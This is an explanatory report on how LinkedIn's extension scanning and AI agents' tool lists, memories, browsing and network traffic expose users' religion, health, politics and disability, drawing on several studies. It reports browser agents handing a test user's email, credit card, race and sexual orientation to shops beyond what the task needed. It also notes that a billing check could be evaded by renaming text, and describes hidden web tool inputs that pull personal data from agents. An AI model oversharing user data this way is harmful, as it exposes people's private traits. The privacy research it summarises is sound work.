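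Fairlinked treats each of these extensions as proof of a belief or condition, which is more than their descriptions support. Anti-Zionist Tag labels the LinkedIn profiles of anti-Zionists. Its users may want to avoid those people or find them, so installing it shows an interest in the subject more clearly than a position on it. Someone who blocks political posts may hold any political views, or none. PordaAI is much stronger evidence of a user's religion, because few people who aren't Muslim would have a reason to install it.

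LinkedIn might have an innocent reason for some of these entries. It might list any extension that reads or alters its site, whatever the subject. Anti-Zionist Tag changes LinkedIn's pages, and the names of the two political blockers suggest that they do too. This explanation fits PordaAI and No more Musk less easily, and LinkedIn has not published a reason for each entry.

un-nf's *LinkedIn is scanning browser extensions* started a forum discussion in which one commenter pointed out that PordaAI, Anti-Zionist Tag and simplify had all disappeared from Chrome's store. The commenter suspected that the extensions had secretly been collecting data. That would fit LinkedIn's account, but developers also withdraw extensions for ordinary reasons, and the commenter offered no evidence about these three.

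### Scanning people who have logged in

A news site that detected PordaAI in an anonymous visitor's browser would learn only that somebody using it was probably Muslim. LinkedIn can link the same result to a member's name, photograph, employer and list of colleagues, and that link remains even if the member deletes cookies or buys a new computer.

A profile can also make an ordinary extension more revealing. The 509 job search tools have 1.4 million users between them. If a member who lists a current employer has one installed, LinkedIn could guess that the member is thinking of leaving. Some users will be recruiters or careers advisers, but their job titles would help LinkedIn rule them out. LinkedIn already sees which vacancies members look at on its own site, so it would learn most about people who search elsewhere. There is no evidence that it has passed such guesses to employers.

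LinkedIn can also combine results from colleagues. If several people at a company have Apollo, a sales tool that competes with LinkedIn's, the company is probably an Apollo customer. Fairlinked argues that LinkedIn could learn the religious make-up of a workforce in the same way. This is unlikely, because even if all 5,000 PordaAI users were among LinkedIn's more than one billion members, they would be at most one member in 200,000. The scan could expose a few Muslim employees but would miss nearly all the others.

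### LinkedIn's reply

LinkedIn told BleepingComputer that Fairlinked's claims were "plain wrong", according to The Next Web's *LinkedIn is secretly scanning your browser for 6,000 extensions* (2026). The company said it looks for extensions that copy members' data without their consent or otherwise break its rules. In a forum post quoted in SecurityWeek's *BrowserGate*, it said the results also help it understand why an account is requesting unusually large amounts of other members' data. It denied using the results to infer sensitive information.

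A sworn statement from February 2026 supports part of this account. Milinda Lakkam, who manages LinkedIn's technical defences against scraping, told a German court that the company could not have traced the causes of some service failures without extension detection. She also said that LinkedIn's models do not take particular extensions into account, but that the company may have acted against members who "happen to have" a certain extension.

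These two statements could both be true, although Fairlinked calls them contradictory. LinkedIn could restrict an account because it requests thousands of profiles an hour, without checking which extension is responsible. In that case, it is less clear how the scan helps enforcement. The published extracts do not show whether LinkedIn used scan results to choose whom to warn, as Fairlinked alleges.

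The two sides also disagree about whether LinkedIn disclosed the scanning. Fairlinked says that LinkedIn's privacy policy never mentions it. Pixel Magazine's *LinkedIn ganha em tribunal, mas a extensão do problema fica em aberto* (2026) reports that the company pointed to a passage about using cookies and similar technologies to collect information on the browser and its add-ons. An extension is an add-on, so the passage covers the subject in general terms, but few readers would gather from it that LinkedIn tests their browsers for thousands of named extensions, including a filter for Muslims.

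### Fairlinked's interest in the case

Fairlinked has a commercial dispute with LinkedIn through its president, Steven Morell, who is also a managing director of the Estonian company Teamfluence. LinkedIn restricted Teamfluence's extension for allegedly breaking its rules. McKay (2026), in *LinkedIn Gets ‘Browsergate’ Proposed Class Actions Thrown Out*, reports that LinkedIn accused Teamfluence of using the extension to scrape LinkedIn's data.

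Teamfluence asked the Regional Court of Munich for a preliminary injunction against LinkedIn under the Digital Markets Act, competition law and data protection law. The Next Web reported that the court refused in January 2026, finding that LinkedIn had not unlawfully obstructed Teamfluence or discriminated against it. Lakkam's statement is dated 6 February, so either the court refused later than reported or she made the statement for another stage of the dispute.

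LinkedIn's critics and defenders have both read too much into these proceedings. Fairlinked says in a press release, *Class Action Filed in California Federal Court* (2026), that the case concerned a suspended account, that nobody raised BrowserGate in it, and that the plaintiffs have appealed. The refusal therefore did not establish that the scan was lawful. Lakkam also did not admit to profiling anyone, although one article quoted in the forum discussion reported her cautious wording as an outright confession that LinkedIn had punished people for their extensions.

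BleepingComputer tested the code for itself, so Morell's interest does not cast doubt on it. That interest matters more when considering what Fairlinked chose to emphasise. As an association of toolmakers, Fairlinked has good reason to lead with religion and disability, because they worry the public more than what happens to sales software.

### An independent look at the list

Tyler Reguly, a researcher at the security company Fortra, installed and tested about a tenth of the listed extensions. Many behaved badly. One reopened its own tab whenever he closed it, and others changed his home page or added bookmarks. Many could scrape data, and most were little known. He told SecurityWeek that he saw no sign of malicious intent, and he called the affair "a giant nothingburger". He criticized LinkedIn only for not telling members about the problematic extensions it found.

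Reguly estimated from his sample that LinkedIn could detect about 2,000 of the 6,000 extensions, though Spectroscopy may find others.

His test supports LinkedIn's explanation for much of the list but provides less evidence about the sensitive entries. If he chose his sample at random, it would have contained only one of Fairlinked's ten examples on average. He also argued that a company intent on profiling its users would have better methods. Better methods do exist for recognising a returning browser, but LinkedIn rarely needs to do that because its members log in. Detecting one prayer extension or content filter may reveal more about a member's religion than any number of hardware details.

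### Collection and profiling

The published evidence shows that LinkedIn detects extensions and sends their IDs to its servers, but not that it has sorted anyone by religion, politics or disability. The entries in the code have no labels for an extension's purpose, and the categories come from Fairlinked's analysis. LinkedIn could keep such labels on its servers, where outsiders cannot look, so nobody can confirm its denial by examining the code in a browser, although a regulator with access to the company's systems could.

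The denial also covers only how LinkedIn uses the results. As long as LinkedIn keeps the extension IDs with members' accounts, it could look up the extensions at any time and work out what they suggest about the members. None of the published material establishes how long LinkedIn keeps the IDs.

Members can avoid the extension scan by opening LinkedIn in Firefox, or in a separate Chrome profile with no extensions installed. LinkedIn could still collect many details of the device. Another commenter in the forum discussion recommends downloading an extension's source code and installing it by hand, which normally gives it a different ID. A request for the known file address then fails, but the extension no longer updates itself, so its user could miss security fixes.

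### Other websites and the response in Europe

It is unclear how many other websites scan for extensions. Many look for ad blockers, and at least one commercial fingerprinting product can detect extensions. One person in the forum discussion called the practice fairly standard for device fingerprinting, but gave no count. Researchers could estimate how common it is by visiting many websites and recording requests for extension files, but they would need accounts to detect scans that run only after a login.

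It is also unclear whether LinkedIn has changed its scan since April 2026. Fairlinked described it as still active on 7 April. LinkedIn later defended the practice in a California federal court, where a judge dismissed two lawsuits in September because the plaintiffs had not shown that their own extensions revealed anything private.

Fairlinked has complained to the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024), LinkedIn's main EU privacy regulator, fined the company €310 million over behavioural analysis and targeted advertising, but that decision came before the BrowserGate report and did not concern extensions. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the regulator has opened an inquiry into the scan, though it could be making unannounced enquiries. According to an article quoted in the forum discussion, a criminal investigation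 is open, but this is unconfirmed.

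## What an AI agent's configuration tells the model provider

A model provider receives the names of a user's tools with a plain-language description of each, whereas LinkedIn had to test for each extension by its ID and then work out what the extension was for. The provider usually also knows whose tools they are, because the user has an account.

### What a request contains

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the agent's software has to send the provider everything the model needs. A request normally contains the agent's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), its tool definitions, the conversation so far, and the results of any earlier tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's system combines the tool definitions and the developer's instructions into a single system prompt.

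Many tool definitions come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that the user has connected. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool named "get_weather", with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required input, a city or zip code.

The simplest agent programs send the model the tool definitions from every connected server at the start of each conversation, according to Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices*. If Dana first asks her agent to convert a recipe from cups to grams, the provider receives the definition of her glucose tool along with the recipe. With Anthropic's models, the software sends the definitions again with every later request, as Anthropic's *Tool search tool* explains. A provider that compared requests over several weeks could see when she connected or dropped a service.

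Agents can also have *skills*, which are folders of instructions for particular jobs, such as filling in PDF forms. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt at the start. The model reads the full instructions only if the user asks for something that matches the description. The description must cover what the skill does and when to use it, so it can reveal more than the name. A *plugin* is a package that can add several tools and skills at once, each with its own description.

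### Four connections and what they suggest

Suppose Dana is Muslim and has connected her agent to a server for prayer times and to her party's voter database. The agent also has a skill that prepares documents for screen readers. The names and descriptions below are invented but follow the usual format.

| Name | Description the provider receives | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
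| get_prayer_times | Returns the five daily prayer times and the direction of Mecca for a city | She is Muslim | She plans meetings with Muslim colleagues |
| search_voters | Searches the party's voter records by street. For approved volunteers only | She supports the party | She is a contractor who maintains the records |
| read_glucose | Returns the wearer's latest blood sugar readings | She has diabetes | She tracks her diet, or looks after someone with diabetes |
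| screen-reader-format | Formats documents for screen readers. Use for letters and newsletters | She is blind | She writes for blind readers |

The last guess would be wrong. Dana can see, and she uses the skill for the party's newsletter because some of its readers are blind.

The voter database is stronger evidence than a canvassing app from a public store, because the party decides who may connect to it. MCP also lets a server offer different tools to different users, depending on their permissions. If the party gave only its organisers a tool for assigning volunteers to streets, having that tool would suggest Dana was an organiser.

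A tool definition's input format can also reveal personal information, because it may list the permitted values. A medication reminder set up for one person, for example, might list that person's drugs. If a developer turns on strict checking of a tool's inputs, Anthropic stores the format separately for up to 24 hours after its last use. Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns customers who handle patient records to keep patient information out of these formats, because the stored copy lacks the protection that prompts and responses get.

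Once the agent calls a tool, the provider can rule out some of the other reasons the user might have installed it. Someone who looks up prayer times every morning is probably not doing so just to plan a single meeting. If the agent reads data from a glucose monitor, the readings normally pass through the model too, and they may show whether the wearer has diabetes.

As with extensions, the guesses in the table are based on each tool's purpose and have no measured error rate. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 privacy weaknesses in eight agents that operate a web browser, but the study did not test whether a provider could infer traits from a tool list. The risk arises because the provider receives the list, can link it to an account, and has a model that can interpret it.

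### Loading tools only when needed

Providers now offer *tool search*, which lets a model look for a tool when a task requires it. It is mainly meant to save money and reduce mistakes. Anthropic estimates that the tool definitions from a typical set of five workplace servers take up about 55,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before the model does any work. Tool search usually cuts this by more than 85%. It also helps the model choose the right tool, which becomes harder when there are more than 30 to 50.

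The effect on privacy depends on who runs the search. In Anthropic's version, the agent's software still sends the full definition of every tool to Anthropic's servers, which search them and pass the model only the ones it needs. Developers can write their own search, but if they use Anthropic's system to load the results, they still have to send Anthropic every definition that the search might return.

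OpenAI's *Tool search* lets developers either declare all the tools in advance for OpenAI to search, or run the search in their own software and send only the matches.

| Method | What the model has at the start | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Load everything | Every definition | Every definition |
| Anthropic's tool search | The search tool and any tools set to load at once | Every definition |
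| OpenAI's hosted search | The name and description of each separate tool, or only of the server or group it belongs to | Every tool or server the developer declared |
| Search in the agent's own software, as OpenAI allows | The search tool | The model's search requests and the tools that match |

With the last method, Dana's recipe question doesn't have to reveal her glucose monitor. A question about lunch might, because the software would return the glucose tool as a match. OpenAI's hosted search can hide the individual tools in a group from the model at first, but a server name like "Party voter database" is revealing by itself.

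People with only a few tools may get no benefit, because many programs search for tools only when the tool definitions take up a lot of space. The Model Context Protocol guidance suggests switching to search when the definitions fill between 1% and 5% of the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. That is 2,000 to 10,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. Dana's three tools might need only a few hundred. Anthropic's *Tool search*, a guide for developers of agents, gives 5% as an example setting. According to GitHub's *Tool search*, GitHub's command-line coding agent also waits for a threshold, and it loads every tool at the start if the chosen model does not support searching.

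### What the provider can keep

A provider may hold four kinds of record about an agent's user: the content of requests, data about how the person uses the product, a list of connected accounts, and stored memories or instructions. A provider's promise about one kind may not cover the others. The terms below are Anthropic's. OpenAI, Google and Meta each set their own, so the same limits may not apply to their agents.

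Request content includes the tool definitions as well as the conversation. How long Anthropic keeps this content depends on the account type and the user's choices. The periods below come from two Anthropic pages, *How long do you store my data?* and *Data usage*, the second of which covers its programming agent, Claude Code.

| Situation | How long Anthropic may keep the content |
|---|---|
| A consumer deletes a chat | Up to 30 days after deletion |
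| A consumer uses Claude Code and does not allow training | 30 days |
| A consumer allows training | Up to 5 years |
| A consumer sends feedback on a conversation | 5 years |
| Automated safety systems flag a conversation | Up to 2 years |
| An organisation has a zero data retention agreement | Not stored after the response, with exceptions |

Consumers choose whether Anthropic may train models on their conversations, although Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its safety systems. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the training data exclude raw content from connected services, including MCP servers, unless it is copied directly into the conversation. Dana's stored readings would therefore be excluded, but a week of readings that she pasted into a chat might be included. The page does not mention tool names or definitions, so it is unclear whether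 a tool name such as "get_prayer_times" counts as raw content.

By default, Claude Code separately reports its speed, reliability and patterns of use to Anthropic, without any code or file paths, and users can turn this off. Before it fetches a web page, Claude Code also sends Anthropic the site's hostname to compare it with a list of unsafe sites. This reveals more than the usage data, because the hostname might belong to a mosque or a diabetes clinic. Claude Code does this even when the user gets the model through another company, such as Amazon. The setting that blocks other non-essential traffic does not stop the check, which has its own switch. According to its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic also automatically receives IP addresses and device or advertising identifiers.

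The list of connected accounts can be revealing even when the agent is idle. A provider that hosts an agent normally has to store the connections so that the agent can reuse them. Ukani and colleagues note that many browser agents connect to their users' email, calendars and social media. OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that Dots can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure does not measure how many connected their email or calendar.

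Stored memories and instructions can make inference unnecessary. If Dana's agent has a note that reads "No calls during Friday prayers", the provider receives a direct statement about Dana's religious practice whenever the software includes the note in a request. Developers who use Anthropic's memory tool choose where to store the notes and can keep them on the user's own computer. Users of Anthropic's chat service have to upload their custom skills, and Anthropic keeps skill definitions under its standard retention policy. Claude Code saves a readable transcript of each session on the user's computer for 30 days by default, so someone who shares the computer might find it.

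Anthropic promises not to sell users' data, and its *Claude is a space to think* commits to keeping advertisements out of conversations with its models. These promises remove two common reasons for sorting people by religion or health. They do not prevent a company from inferring these traits for another purpose, such as deciding which accounts to investigate for misuse.

### How Anthropic recognised outside programs

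At least one provider has examined the configuration text in requests and acted on what it found. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from using flat-rate Claude subscriptions to run outside agent programs such as OpenClaw (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). Customers could still use those programs if they paid by usage. A month later the company allowed them on subscriptions again, but with a separate monthly credit (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026).

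To enforce such a rule, Anthropic had to distinguish outside programs from its own. According to MindStudio, a company that sells software for building agents, Claude Code's system prompt included a summary of recent changes to the user's files, and Anthropic's check searched that text for certain names. A user who had saved a file called "hermes.md" could therefore be charged by usage, as if they were running an outside program. Anthropic's support staff at first refused to compensate one customer. After the story spread, an employee apologised and called the error a bug in the detection of third-party programs.

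A member of the OpenClaw team who posts as steipete complained that Anthropic was blocking parts of the program's system prompt. He said people could get around the check by changing a few names.

The check was meant to identify programs, and there is no sign that Anthropic used it to learn about a customer's beliefs or health. Still, it went through all four steps from signal to decision and changed someone's bill. The system treated a name in a file as proof of what the user was doing, and an observer could make a similar mistake about religion.

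### Defences and their costs

Running the model on the user's own computer protects the user most completely, because no model provider receives the request. This requires a powerful computer, and models that fit on one are usually less capable than the best hosted models. Few products work this way. Seven of the eight browser agents that Ukani and colleagues tested sent details of the browser and of each page to a model on remote servers, according to Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices*. Even with a local model, the user has to check whether the agent's software sends data to its maker, and a remote tool server still receives the calls to its tools.

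Dana could instead use two accounts, one for the party's work and another for her health and religion, so that neither would show the whole list. However, no single agent would then have all three tools, so she could no longer have one plan a canvassing route around prayers and meals. If both accounts are with the same provider, the provider might still link them through her IP address, device or payment card.

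Neutral tool names hide only part of what a tool reveals. A developer could rename "read_glucose" to "read_sensor" and shorten its description to "Returns the latest value", but the values would still look like blood sugar readings. The agent would probably also work less well. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well a model uses tools, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each. Most users could not make the change themselves, because the server's developer writes the definitions. Renaming works best against an observer that searches for particular words, as the OpenClaw dispute showed, and much less well against a language model that can interpret the results.

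Disconnecting a server when it isn't needed is simpler. If Dana connects the voter database only on the days she canvasses, the provider doesn't receive its definition on other days, though it may still have older requests. The drawback is mostly inconvenience. Agent software can do some of this automatically by connecting to a server only when a task needs it. But if it adds or removes tools in the middle of a conversation, the provider may have to reprocess text it had stored for reuse. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that this can outweigh the savings from removing the definitions, and recommends disconnecting servers between conversations.

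Software can also keep tool results away from the model. The model writes a short program that calls the tools, the program runs in an isolated environment, and only its final output goes back to the model. Dana's agent could calculate her average blood sugar for the week this way and return one number instead of hundreds of readings. The provider would still learn that she has a glucose tool, because the model needs the tool's description to write the program. This keeps the readings from the provider only if the isolated environment is outside the provider's control. In Anthropic's hosted version, the program runs on the company's own servers, which may keep data for up to 30 days.

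Organisations can limit retention by contract. Under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses once it has returned the response. Subscribers such as Dana cannot get one, because it does not cover consumer plans. To stay within the agreement, an organisation must give up some features, including skills and direct connections from Anthropic's service to MCP servers. It also loses access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and their later versions, which require 30 days of retention unless Anthropic makes an exception. Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years. It also still processes the tool list while answering a request, so the agreement mainly protects against later searches, leaks and legal demands.

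The easiest steps for an individual are to turn off training on their data, remove connections they no longer use, and avoid storing revealing notes in the agent's memory. Someone who could lose a job or face violence if their religion or politics became known has a stronger reason to use a local model despite its limits.

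## What an AI agent reveals to websites, tool servers and networks

A local model keeps the user's tool list away from model providers, but the agent still opens websites, calls outside tools and sends traffic over someone else's network. The operators of those websites, tool servers and networks usually see less of the user's software inventory than a model provider does, though they can learn a good deal from what the agent does.

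### How a website recognises a browser agent

A browser agent usually runs in a real browser, often the same version of Chrome that millions of people use, so a website can't recognise it by the browser's name alone. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website to find out what else distinguishes agents from people.

Researchers tested seven agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided between booking a flight, shopping and replying to a forum post. They also recorded 546 sessions in which 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

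For each visit, the researchers calculated 418 features of the browser, such as its fonts and time zone, and 50 features of the visitor's behaviour, such as the time between key presses. They trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. This one scored 0.82 with browser features alone, more than 0.999 with behaviour alone, and 1 with both.

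Browser features did worse because they mostly describe the computer. On the same Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser fingerprints. But the agents entered text differently. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted it. Claude normally changed the contents of a field without pressing any keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus typed, with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, much faster and more regularly than the students. Mouse movement was another strong sign of an agent. The students' pointers moved continuously across the page, while the agents' jumped straight to whatever they were about to click.

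The near-perfect scores come from tasks the classifier was trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 with behaviour alone, but stayed above 0.93 with both kinds of features. The classifier also covered only these seven agents, and students do not represent all human visitors. People who use a screen reader or voice control may click without moving a pointer, so a site that treats such clicks as proof of an agent could block disabled visitors.

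Websites can also look for an agent before it clicks or types anything. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents, several older automation tools and human users to a set of test sites, then tried to work out which tool, if any, had made each of the 1,383 visits. They relied partly on TLS, the system that encrypts web connections. A browser opens a TLS connection by listing the encryption methods it supports, and this list varies between programs.

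| Evidence | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---:|
| TLS settings | 45% |
| Internet address and network | 60% |
| TLS settings, address and network | 81% |
| Browser features | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

Agents on the researchers' own computers were harder to distinguish from human users by their connections, because they had the same internet address and often the same TLS settings. Agents in a company's data centre were easier to distinguish. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported an unusual screen size and 13 processor cores. Attempts at disguise sometimes made agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI gave websites an outdated browser version, but a script on the page could still read the real one.

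Browser features worked better in Fayolle and colleagues' study than in FP-Agent, but the two studies tested different agents and collected different features. All the local visits in the Fayolle study came from two Linux computers, so the 93% may not hold across the variety of computers people own.

A site may be able to identify the language model behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same software for operating a browser and set them 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. A script recorded their clicks, scrolling, key presses and timing. Identification from these records had an F1 score of 0.96 for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks and 0.45 for the least recognisable on another, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing.

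Timing was the most useful evidence. Random pauses between actions made the classifier less accurate, but retraining it on visits with pauses restored most of its accuracy. A classifier trained on one browser-operating program did little better than chance on another, so a site would need examples of each combination of model and program. Lugoloobi and colleagues worry mainly about security, because an attacker who knows the model can choose tricks that work against it.

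### Why recognising an agent is not enough

None of these studies tried to infer anything about the agent's user. If Muslims and non-Muslims are equally likely to use ChatGPT Agent, detecting the agent doesn't help a site infer whether its user is Muslim. Detecting an agent designed for blind people, however, would suggest that the user has a disability.

To infer a user's religion, a site would normally need evidence from the agent's actions, such as a search for halal restaurants or the information it enters in a form. To use the guess elsewhere, the site would also need to link the visit to that user. A login would provide that link, but the agent's fingerprint often would not, because thousands of customers may share the same kind of remote browser.

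A remote browser can hide some of a user's software. It does not contain Dana's image filter, so a site that scans for extensions would not find the filter. Claude for Chrome works inside the user's own browser, so Dana's filter and logins remain available.

A scan may also find extensions that the user never chose. Ukani and colleagues found that one version of Browser Use came with an ad blocker and an extension that accepts cookie banners. A site could mistake these for the user's choices when the agent's developer had made them.

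### What agents tell websites directly

An agent may disclose personal information that a site would otherwise have to infer. Ukani and colleagues found 30 weaknesses in eight browser agents, including six cases of agents giving personal data to websites.

The researchers invented a user called Sarah and told each agent about her in several ways, such as in an earlier message or its personalisation settings. They sent the agent to a shop page and asked it to find the cheapest shoes. The page linked to product pages on other websites, which the user had not mentioned. Some of these product pages showed the price but offered a discount in return for personal information, while others hid the price until the visitor gave that information.

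Browserbase's Director and Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic tool that operates a whole desktop, gave the sites Sarah's email address, postcode, login details, age, gender, sexual orientation and race, even when the price was already visible. Director also gave away her credit card number. Claude Computer Use tried to do the same, but a safety alert stopped it. Claude for Chrome disclosed only her age and postcode, and only when it needed them to see the price. In one test, ChatGPT Agent worked out a postcode from its internet address and sent it. The other agents mostly entered made-up details or reported that they couldn't get the price.

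The first three agents disclosed information from an earlier message in the conversation. A user might mention her diabetes while planning meals and not expect the agent to repeat it to a shoe shop. The researchers did not test religion, politics or disability, but agents that disclosed someone's race and sexual orientation might well have disclosed those too.

The tests date from autumn 2025, and the agents may have changed since. Director's developers dismissed the report about personal data, while Anthropic asked for more information.

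Some of the other weaknesses make it easier to connect visits to one person. Four agents accepted all cookies in at least one test. Browser Use and Amazon's Nova Act gave trackers more ways than Chrome does to recognise the same browser on different sites.

Agents can also disclose information indirectly. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* distinguishes explicit from implicit disclosure, and disclosure through what an agent writes from disclosure through what it does. If Dana's agent typed "I am Muslim" into a form, it would disclose her religion explicitly in text. If it ticked a filter for halal food, it would disclose her religion implicitly through its behaviour, and the restaurant site would record the click without asking for her religion.

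### Tools that ask for too much

Websites may soon be able to request such details in a form designed for agents. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft proposal that would let a web page offer tools to an agent, much as an MCP server does. The agent would read a tool definition and supply the inputs it lists, instead of navigating a booking form. The draft is not a W3C standard, but Google has been testing it with websites in Chrome.

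Suppose Dana asks her agent only to book a table for four. The restaurant's tool needs a date, a time and the number of guests, but the restaurant could also add inputs for "dietary requirements" and "reason for requirements". The agent has information about Dana's religion and her glucose monitor, so it might enter "halal, low sugar" and "Muslim, has diabetes" to complete the booking. Dana might never see the extra inputs, because the page can offer them to the agent without displaying them to her.

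The proposal's developers call this problem over-parameterisation. Their *security privacy questionnaire* warns that malicious tools can use their inputs to request more personal data than they need. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides from Microsoft, gives the example of an agent that supplies a dress size the user never mentioned in her request. Huang assumes that agents may have access to a user's browsing history and payment details, and to information from several websites at once.

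A fixed rule cannot easily prevent this, because the same input can be necessary for one task and intrusive for another. A restaurant has good reason to ask about allergies, but a shoe shop does not. Google (2026) advises developers to have a second model check each call before the agent makes it, and to include personal information only if the tool strictly requires it. But the website writes the tool definition and can mark any input as required, so the checking model has to assess whether the task needs the information.

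Asking the user would be safer, though people may approve requests without reading them if they see too many. According to Google (2026), the draft includes a way to request the user's input while a tool is running, but in September 2026 developers were still discussing how consent should work.

The draft also allows assistive technologies to call a page's tools. This could make websites easier for disabled people to use. But if a site's operator could tell these calls apart from an ordinary agent's, they would learn that the visitor probably has a disability.

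### What a tool server learns

Dana's agent connects to an MCP server through a *client*, the part of the agent's software that handles the connection. The client normally sends the server its name, its version and the optional features it supports. In earlier versions of the protocol, it did this once, at the start of the connection. The server then sends a list of its tools, which the agent can call.

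The client's name usually reveals no more than a browser's name does, although a client made for blind users would be an exception. The server also sees an internet address. If the agent runs on Dana's computer, this is normally her address, which gives her approximate location. If it runs in a company's data centre, the server sees the company's address instead. Many servers require a login, which links every call to an account.

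Dana's prayer-time server does not normally receive the definitions of her other tools, but her agent can still send it information from them when it calls the server's own tool. Suppose that tool accepts a location and an optional note. The server receives whatever the agent enters in those fields, including any information from her other tools.

| What the agent enters | What the server could infer |
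|---|---|
| "Leeds", once | Someone wants prayer times for Leeds |
| "Leeds", every morning for a month | The user probably prays regularly |
| The exact location of a party office, several evenings a week | The user may work or volunteer for the party |
| A note: "Leave time to check blood sugar before canvassing" | The user probably has diabetes and is politically active |

The last entry combines facts from all three of her connections. The agent included these facts in its call to the prayer-time server, so the server did not have to detect the other two connections.

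Dana could reveal less by choosing a server that accepts only a city, or a prayer-time program that calculates the times on her own computer. Agent software can also show her each input before sending it, as the protocol's documentation recommends. This works for occasional calls, but most people wouldn't check every input if an agent made fifty calls to plan a week.

### Detecting an agent on the user's own computer

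Some programs that run language models or MCP servers on a user's computer accept connections through a numbered *port*. Other programs on the same computer can connect to this port, and for many years web pages could try to as well.

A script on a web page could check whether a visitor was running a particular program by sending a request to the port that the program normally uses on the visitor's own computer. If the program was running, it would answer, and although the browser would usually prevent the script from reading the answer, the script could still tell that the request had succeeded. The request would fail if nothing was using the port. A page could test for several programs this way, but the result was not certain, because two programs can use the same port.

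Companies have used this method to detect other software. In 2020, eBay's website checked visitors' computers for remote-control programs, apparently to detect fraud.

Many local MCP servers cannot be found this way because they exchange messages directly with the agent's software and do not open a port. Even a successful test often reveals little. A program for running language models suggests an interest in technology or privacy but not a religion, though one that connects to a glucose monitor would reveal more. The greatest exposure would come from a misconfigured MCP server that let any website read its responses, because a page could then obtain its full list of tools.

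Since version 142, released in October 2025, Chrome has asked users for permission before letting a public website connect to their computer or to other devices on their local network. At launch, however, the permission did not cover WebSockets, the type of connection that eBay's script had used.

The permission also does not limit what a site does once it has access. Someone might allow a site to connect to a printer or a local agent without realising that the site could then look for other programs. Browser agents could also create a risk by answering the prompt for their users. Ukani and colleagues did not test this permission, but they found that Browser Use automatically allowed every site to send notifications.

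### What the network can infer

Network operators can often see which domains a computer contacts, and an agent gives them much more of this information than a person does. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that run on the user's own computer and research a question by visiting many websites. A single request led an agent to visit between 70 and 140 domains, in a short burst that an observer could easily separate from other traffic.

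The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Jeong and colleagues list internet providers, VPN services, and company and government firewalls among the possible observers. The observer in their study could see domain names, visit times and the amount of data, but not full page addresses, page contents or the user's prompt to the agent.

In the first experiment, the researchers tried to reconstruct prompts from lists of domains. They gave a language model five examples, each pairing a list with the prompt that had produced it, then gave it a new list and asked it to write the likely prompt. Another model compared the reconstructed prompt with the original and gave it four scores between 0 and 1.

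| What the score compares | Average score in the main setup |
|---|---:|
| The user's goal, such as comparing or booking something | 0.77 |
| The type of website or service needed | 0.74 |
| The specific subject | 0.52 |
| The level of detail, such as a country instead of a city | 0.64 |

The paper's headline result is that the attack recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in prompts. This figure refers to the first two rows, not the share of prompts the model reconstructed. The model was better at recognising that someone wanted medical advice than at identifying the illness. The first two scores fell to 0.54 and 0.59 with Browser Use, an agent that explored less widely.

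### Inferring traits from a week of requests

In the second experiment, which is closer to attribute inference, Jeong and colleagues took profiles of invented people from an existing dataset, each with 32 traits. For each person, they chose five traits and had a language model write 21 to 35 prompts that stated or hinted at them. An agent carried out the prompts over seven sessions, which represented a week of use. Another model then guessed all 32 traits from the domains the agent had visited.

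The researchers tested 35 of these invented people and counted a trait as accurately inferred if its score was above 0.7. The model accurately inferred 12 to 14 traits for most of them, and the often-quoted figure of 19 is the maximum. With only three sessions, it usually inferred 6 to 10 accurately.

The traits it inferred varied from person to person, but these 15 had the highest average scores:

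| Trait | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Health insurance | 0.98 |
| Veteran status | 0.90 |
| Employment status | 0.88 |
| Language spoken at home | 0.86 |
| Marital status, sex, race, religion, household type | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| Political views, citizenship, education, family members, place of birth, income | 0.66 to 0.70 |

Disability was one of the 32 traits but did not reach the top 15.

For many answers of more than one word, the researchers scored how similar the guess was in meaning to the truth. A wrong answer could therefore earn partial credit, so a score of 0.75 for religion does not mean that three guesses in four were right. The scores also need to be compared with a baseline. If nine in ten of the invented people had never served in the armed forces, answering "not a veteran" every time would score 0.90.

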